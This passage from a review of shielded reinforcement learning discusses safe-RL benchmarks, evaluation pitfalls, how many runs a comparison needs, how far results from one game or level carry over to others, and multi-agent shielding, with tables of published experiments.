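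The settings of the learning algorithm can matter as much as the choice of method. In one CRAX task, changing one setting, the limit on how far each update could alter the policy, raised the rewards of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81. A fair test of a shield would therefore also tune the unshielded agent.

Even a complete record of costs can mislead, because a total doesn't show how severe each violation was. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) compares two routes with similar total costs. On one, the agent spends up to eight steps in a row in the forbidden zone, and on the other no more than three. The paper proposes measuring the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps as a share of the episode. This would be useful for a robot that can leave a hazardous area, but not for a game that ends at the first fall.

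An agent can also avoid violations by doing nothing useful, so *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) counts an episode as a success only if the agent achieves its goal and stays within the safety limit. By this measure, a shield that keeps the agent out of the lava but blocks the way to the goal scores zero.

They also calculate how high the true failure rate could be, given the number of failures in a test. Their formula requires an agent to complete 230 episodes without a failure before we can be 90% confident that it fails in at most 1% of episodes. For a limit of 0.1%, the agent must complete 2,302. CRAX tests each trained agent in 128 episodes, which is enough to estimate an average cost but too few to confirm a failure rate of at most 1%.

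### What the scores leave out

None of the four benchmarks measures how much work it takes to build a safety model. MiniGridSafe requires almost none, but testing a model-based shield in HASARD would first require describing the relevant parts of a Doom level. *safe-control-gym*, the robot suite of Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021), is a useful compromise. It supplies equations for how each system moves and can disturb the robot's controls, sensor readings and physical properties in repeatable ways. A researcher could build a shield from the equations and then measure how well it works when the robot no longer follows them exactly.

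Pranger and Könighofer also do not report how long their shields took to compute or how many states the models had. In CRAX, a full training run of 500 million steps took 13 minutes in one task. The shield for the largest Pac-Man maze took 5.5 hours of processor time, about as long as 25 such runs. The hardware was very different, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that saving training steps helps little when simulation is fast and the shield is slow to compute. Saving steps matters more when each step is expensive, as on a real robot.

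Pranger and Könighofer also kept the shield on throughout training and report no test without it, so the agent in the pursuit game may have learned nothing about evading its opponent. The Snake researchers' design was better because they tested their trained agents both with and without a shield.

An error in the safety specification is the hardest problem to detect, because the shield and the violation count usually rely on the same definition. If the specification leaves out a hazard, like the enemies in the first Seaquest test, the shield doesn't protect against it and the count stays at zero.

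*AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test games from 2017, offers a remedy. Each game has a second score, hidden from the agent, that measures the behaviour the designers want. In some games this score differs from the reward, so an agent can earn the maximum reward and still do badly on the hidden score. A shield could be tested in the same way if one person wrote its specification and another decided separately which outcomes count as harm.

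## How far a result from one game carries over to other tasks

The table lists the main experiments that compared agents with and without a shield. "Unknown" means that the researchers don't report a figure.

| Study | Task | Learner | What the shield knew beforehand | Unit counted | Runs | Effect on learning speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Alshiekh and colleagues | Two grid worlds | Q-learning | Exact map | Episodes | Unknown | Mostly faster |
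| Alshiekh and colleagues | Driving around a block | Deep Q-network | Which walls are near | Episodes | Unknown | Faster |
| Alshiekh and colleagues | Water tank | Q-learning, SARSA | Range of inflow and outflow | Episodes | Unknown | Faster |
| Alshiekh and colleagues | Seaquest | Deep Q-network | Rules for oxygen and divers | Episodes | Unknown | None |
| Jansen and colleagues | Pac-Man, warehouse | Approximate Q-learning | Map and opponents' usual behaviour | Episodes | Unknown | Higher scores, speed unknown |
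| *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* | Snake | Deep Q-network | Map and opponent's behaviour | Steps | Unknown | Higher reward in training, no better player afterwards |
| Goodall and Belardinelli | Five Atari games | DreamerV3 | Nothing, but labels marked violations during training | Frames | 1 | Best score higher in three games, speed unknown |
| Carr and colleagues | Six grid worlds with hidden information | REINFORCE and four others | All possible transitions and the goal | Episodes or steps | Unknown | From much faster (Obstacle) to worse (short Refuel episodes) |
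| Waga and colleagues | Seven tasks | PPO, deep Q-network | Which events are unsafe | Episodes and steps | 30 | Faster in two, slower in two |
| Shperberg and colleagues | LavaGrid | PPO | Nothing, but labels marked fatal actions | Steps | 5 | Only shielded agents found the best policy |
| Könighofer and colleagues | Drone avoiding another drone | PPO | Map, with a worst-case opponent | Unknown | 5 | Much faster |
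| Pranger and Könighofer | Slippery cliff, pursuit | PPO | Complete model of the game | Unknown | 5 | High reward earlier |
| Brorholt and colleagues | Five small tasks | Q-learning | All possible transitions | Episodes | 100 | No speed-up reported, temporary drops in three |
| Galesloot and colleagues | Four tasks with recorded data | SPIBB, DUIPI | Possible transitions, unsafe states and targets | Recordings | 1,000 | Fewer recordings needed |

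### What the large gains have in common

Shields tended to help most where unshielded agents died early and often, rewards were rare, the safety model was accurate, and the safety rules also guided the agent towards the goal. Obstacle, the maze of traps, met all four conditions.

Tasks with small gains or losses usually lacked at least one of these conditions. Accidents were rare in Evade, and the first Seaquest shield did not account for the enemies. In Gridworld and SideWalk, the shield's model had to be inferred from the agent's mistakes, and the shield probably blocked useful moves. In Refuel, the safety rules kept the rover off the fastest route.

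There are exceptions. In the gravity task, the trained unshielded agent was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes, yet it earned more reward than an agent whose shield had a perfect model. In LavaGrid, lava appeared in only about 6% of episodes, but the penalty for one accident equaled the reward for a hundred successes. Rare rewards don't seem essential to a shield's benefit either. When Carr and colleagues gave their agents extra rewards for approaching the goal, shielded agents still earned more than unshielded ones.

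There are too few studies to establish which condition causes the gains. Four conditions, each present or absent, make 16 combinations, and the experiments cover only some of them. The experiments also differ in learning algorithm, reward and unit of measurement. Researchers tend to choose dangerous tasks, because a safe task has no unsafe actions for a shield to block, so the gains are probably smaller in the average task than in the average experiment.

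Changing one thing within one task gives better evidence. Jansen and colleagues varied the number of shielded crossings in the warehouse, and Könighofer and colleagues varied the drone's risk threshold, but each result applies to only one task.

A result from one game can carry over in three ways, and the evidence differs for each. A finished shield might work on a new level, the method for building shields might work in a new game, or a shield might speed up training in a new game by as much as it did in the first.

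### Using a shield on a new level

A shield built for one level can be worse than no shield on another. Suppose a designer computes a shield for the ten-cell corridor and leaves it on when the game switches to a random new layout. In each cell, the shield allows only the tile that was solid in the old layout. The chance that the new layout matches the old one in all ten cells is 1 in 1,024. Otherwise, the shield blocks the solid tile in at least one cell, so the agent can never reach the exit, however long it trains. An unshielded agent that remembers its falls would reach the exit in its sixth game on average.

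Designers therefore compute a new shield for each level but reuse the knowledge it was based on. For example, Jansen and colleagues' ghost model was learned in small mazes and used in four others. The win rate rose by 80 percentage points in the smallest of the four and not at all in the largest, so the model was useful in at least some new mazes. But Jansen and colleagues didn't compare it with a model learned in the target maze, so the results don't show how much accuracy was lost by reusing it.

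MiniGridSafe's automatic models make new levels cheap, as long as they are small.

Some changes to a level leave the old shield valid. Carr and colleagues prove that their shields depend only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities or rewards. For example, the same shield still works if a floor becomes more slippery and a robot slides too far in 30% of its moves instead of 10%. The proof no longer applies if someone opens a new passage, because that makes new transitions possible.

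A shield with a risk threshold is more sensitive to a change of level. Suppose an action fails with probability 0.04 and the threshold is 0.05, so the shield allows it. If the probability rises to 0.08 on a new level, a shield built for the original level will still allow the action, although its risk now exceeds the threshold.

One shield can also cover several levels if its model includes every transition possible in any of them. Carr and colleagues' proof covers this case for shields that only avoid bad states, but such a shield may be very strict. For example, a model that covers two corridors with opposite layouts treats both tiles in every cell as rotten, which leaves no safe action.

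Moving the goal is easier to handle if the shield ignores the goal. Such a shield remains valid wherever the goal is, so one table of accidents worked for three different goals in LavaGrid. A reach-avoid shield has to be replaced when the goal moves, because it allows only actions from which the agent can still reach the old goal.

A natural test would be to develop a shield on some randomly generated levels and try it on others, but none of the experiments in the table does this. SideWalk comes closest to having varied levels, since each game starts from one of ten random seeds. Its shielded agents did worse than the unshielded ones. In CarRacing, where the shielded agents' reward was 66% higher, the track was always the same.

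*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes how to train one agent across a family of environments that share the same equations but differ in unknown quantities, which might include a vehicle's braking strength. During each episode, a program narrows the range of possible values for these quantities, and the shield uses the current range. The agent also sees this range, so it can learn to drive differently with good and bad brakes.

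An estimate can be wrong, so the method gives each episode a safety budget. Once the program has used up the budget, it may not narrow the range again in that episode. The budget and the estimates reset at the start of the next episode. The total risk during training is at most the budget per episode multiplied by the number of episodes. With a budget of one in a million and 10,000 episodes, that limit is 1%. Keeping the same limit over a million episodes would require a budget of one in a hundred million, which leaves the program less freedom to learn about each environment.

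### Using the method in a new game

A method carries over to a new game if it works there once a designer has supplied what it needs. The evidence that shields carry over is good for safety and mixed for learning speed. Waga and colleagues' shields reduced unsafe episodes in all seven of their tasks, and Goodall and Belardinelli's reduced violations in all five Atari games. But learning was faster in only two of Waga and colleagues' tasks, and slower in two others.

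Two of the seven tasks came from Alshiekh and colleagues, so they show how different shields perform in similar tasks. In the water tank, both kinds of shield sped up learning. In the driving task, Alshiekh and colleagues' shield prevented every crash and sped up learning. The shield that Waga and colleagues inferred from experience prevented only 12% of unsafe episodes there and made little difference to learning speed.

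The likely explanation is that the second shield was less accurate, but the driving tasks also differed. Alshiekh and colleagues' car chose among eight headings and moved 3 pixels after each choice. Waga and colleagues' car could only go straight, turn left or turn right, and it moved 30 pixels after each choice, so it had fewer chances to correct a mistake.

Settings that work well in one game may work badly in another. Brorholt and colleagues varied the shield's horizon in five tasks and measured the trained agents' reward and share of unsafe episodes, averaged over 100 runs.

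| Task | Reward, horizon 6 | Reward, horizon 200 | Unsafe, horizon 6 | Unsafe, horizon 200 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Aircraft | 14.50 | 14.89 | 8.2% | 8.3% |
| Antlion | 6.42 | 5.33 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Sinkholes | 48.50 | 57.18 | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| Crossroads | 9.57 | 5.12 | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gravity | 24.61 | 1.24 | 47.1% | 1.5% |

A longer horizon raised the reward by 18% in sinkholes but cut it to almost nothing in gravity. Someone who had tested only the aircraft task would conclude that the horizon hardly matters.

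The amount of data a shield needs can change even between versions of one game. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues found that it changed when they made Pac-Man slip occasionally.

### Why the size of the gain changes

A simple formula shows why a speed-up measured in one game says little about the next. Suppose that, without a shield, a fraction q of episodes end in an accident before the agent reaches the reward, and that with a shield every episode reaches it. The shield then multiplies the number of successful episodes by

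1 / (1 − q)

A shield that works perfectly makes successes 20 times as common in a game where 95% of episodes would otherwise end in an accident. It doubles them where the accident rate is 50%, and raises them by only 11% where the rate is 10%. The largest multiplier is 18 times the smallest, even though the shield works equally well in all three games.

The formula describes how often an agent succeeds, not how quickly it learns from success. In Evade, a shield made a random agent succeed eight times as often, but the trained agent improved only marginally.

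The gain also varied within a single game. In Jansen and colleagues' four Pac-Man mazes, from smallest to largest, the shield raised the average score by 895, 450, 180 and 469 points. The gain shrank over the first three mazes but rose again in the largest, even though the agent never won there. A prediction based on the first three mazes would have been too low.

Oh and colleagues' filter likewise saved far more training in one of their two driving tasks than in the other.

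### Masking invalid actions in strategy games

Strategy games provide a related test because their rules make most commands invalid at any moment. A program can hide these commands from the agent with a mask, as a pre-shield hides unsafe actions. An invalid command usually just wastes a turn, so masking shows how removing actions affects learning when there are no accidents to prevent.

The benefit of masking should grow with the number of actions. Suppose a player has one unit and must select it by choosing its cell on the map. A player choosing at random needs 16 attempts on average on a 4 by 4 map, and 576 on a 24 by 24 map. With a mask, the player selects the unit every time on either map.

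Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, compared masking invalid commands with penalizing each one in a simplified real-time strategy game with maps of several sizes. Agents with masks learned to gather resources on every map, while penalized agents could learn on the smallest map but struggled on larger ones, where some had trouble finding even a first reward.

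Shields might save more training in games with many actions than they have in most experiments so far. The water tank has two actions, most grid worlds have about four, and Atari games have at most 18. The saving would also depend on how many of the actions are unsafe. If a shield blocks 5 actions out of 500, the agent still has 495 to explore.

Masking invalid commands is easier than shielding because the game's rules determine exactly which commands are invalid, so nobody has to build a safety model or choose a threshold. A shield may also block the most rewarding action, while a mask for invalid commands never removes a good move. Results from masking are therefore closer to a best case for shields than to a typical one.

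### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose an unshielded agent needs 100,000 steps on average to reach a target score and a shielded one needs 80,000. The shield really does save 20%. But results vary by chance, and we assume that each agent's step count has a standard deviation of 30,000 from run to run. If each agent has n runs, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

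30,000 × √(2/n)

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times this. If the step counts follow a bell curve, the results look like this:

| Runs per agent | Measured saving, with 95% margin | Chance that the shielded agent looks slower |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20,000 ± 83,000 | 32% |
| 5 | 20,000 ± 37,000 | 15% |
| 30 | 20,000 ± 15,000 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 20,000 ± 8,000 | About 1 in a million |

With one run per agent, the measured difference would have the wrong sign almost a third of the time. With five, the margin of error is still larger than the saving. In practice, the experimenter must also estimate the standard deviation. This is impossible from one run per agent, and doing it from five widens the margin to about 44,000.

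Larger effects take fewer runs to detect. If the shield cut the average from 100,000 steps to 20,000, five runs per agent would be enough to show it clearly, given the same variation. Five runs are reasonable evidence for a very large difference, such as the one in the drone demonstration. An 11% saving, like the one Politowicz and colleagues found in FlappyBird, is much harder to confirm. If results there varied by 30%, an experiment would need about 110 runs per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the saving.

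More runs in one game do not show what happens in other games. Brorholt and colleagues' 100 runs give precise averages for each of their five tasks, but those tasks provide only five cases for judging how shields perform in general. Suppose a shield helps in all of five randomly chosen games. If it helped in only 55% of all games, this would still happen about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). So even then, we could not rule out with 95% confidence that the shield fails to help in 45% of games. Researchers also don't choose games at random, which makes the real uncertainty larger.

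### How an average can hide a loss

Waga and colleagues report results for each of their seven tasks separately. Averaged across the tasks, the reward of their best controllers is 158 without a shield and 202 with one, an increase of 28%. But with a shield, the reward fell by 81% in Gridworld and by 28% in SideWalk. These losses barely affect the average because rewards in both tasks are below one point, while those in CarRacing are in the hundreds. CarRacing alone accounts for 80% of the increase.

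Putting every game on the same scale helps, but an average can still hide declines in individual games. Waga and colleagues also measured the percentage of test episodes in which each trained controller avoided unsafe behaviour. Averaged over the seven tasks, it rose from 90% to 95%, but it fell from 80% to 73% in Gridworld and from 93% to 89% in SideWalk. The average still rose because the increase in Taxi, from 57% to 100%, was larger than both declines combined.

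A study of several games should report the result for each one, or at least how many got worse. Someone planning to use a shield has one task in mind, and the average doesn't show whether that task resembles Taxi or Gridworld.

### Driving, robots and teams

Könighofer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that shields had only recently moved from computer games to robotics and autonomous driving, and called this work "first steps". The driving results come from simulators. For example, Oh and colleagues' car and Politowicz and colleagues' lane-keeping agent both learned faster with a shield. The lane-keeping agent's shield also removed pointless actions.

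The robotics results are mostly about safety, not learning speed. A safety result for a small team may also be too optimistic for a large one. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, robots trained with distillation never collided in teams of three, but collided in up to 13% of episodes in teams of 16.

Teams also make shielding itself difficult. If each robot has five actions, a central shield must check 125 combinations of actions for three robots and about 153 billion for 16. Giving each robot its own shield avoids this, but then no shield can take into account what the other robots will do.

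Suppose two robots wait at opposite ends of a narrow corridor, and either can enter safely if the other stays out. If each robot has its own shield, designed for the worst the other robot could do, neither shield will let its robot enter. A central shield could let one robot in and make the other wait. Könighofer and colleagues note that researchers have developed both central and separate shields, but that most problems of proving safety are undecidable when control is spread over several agents, which means no algorithm can solve every case.

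### What a designer can reuse

The best argument that shields will be widely useful is that they don't depend on the learning algorithm. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that a shield needs only the agent's inputs and outputs, the safety model and the specification. A designer can replace Q-learning with a neural network and keep the same shield. The safety guarantee still holds after this change, but the shield may no longer speed up learning, as the deep Q-networks' difficulties in Intercept showed.

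Safety models can also be much smaller than the full task. The Pac-Man model, for example, leaves out the dots. Jansen and colleagues simplified the calculation further by dividing it into many models of about a million states each, ignoring any ghost too far away to reach the player within the horizon. Alshiekh and colleagues' models were so small that computing each shield for the grid worlds, the car and the water tank took 2 seconds or less. According to Könighofer and colleagues, current methods can handle billions of states, though real applications may need far more.

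The main argument against assuming that a result from one game carries over to other tasks is that each new task needs its own safety model and specification, and the guarantee covers only what they describe. For example, a shield can guarantee that a drone never enters a state marked "collision" without guaranteeing that the drone's vision system will recognise an obstacle.

Learning the model from experience removes only part of this work. Waga and colleagues still had to decide what information to give the shield in each task. For the driving task, they divided the area into squares of 60 by 60 pixels and the car's heading into eight directions, which gives 512 combinations. For CarRacing, they used the colours of certain pixels to tell whether the road ahead was straight or curved. Neither description would be useful in the other task, although both involve driving a car.

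Designers have less modelling to do for each new task if many tasks can share a description. Pranger and Könighofer plan to extend automatic modelling from MiniGridSafe to Isaac Lab, a robot simulator, and PettingZoo, a library of tasks with several agents. That would spare designers much of the modelling work for tasks in those libraries. Before using such a shield on a physical robot, designers would still have to check that the robot behaves as the simulator predicts.
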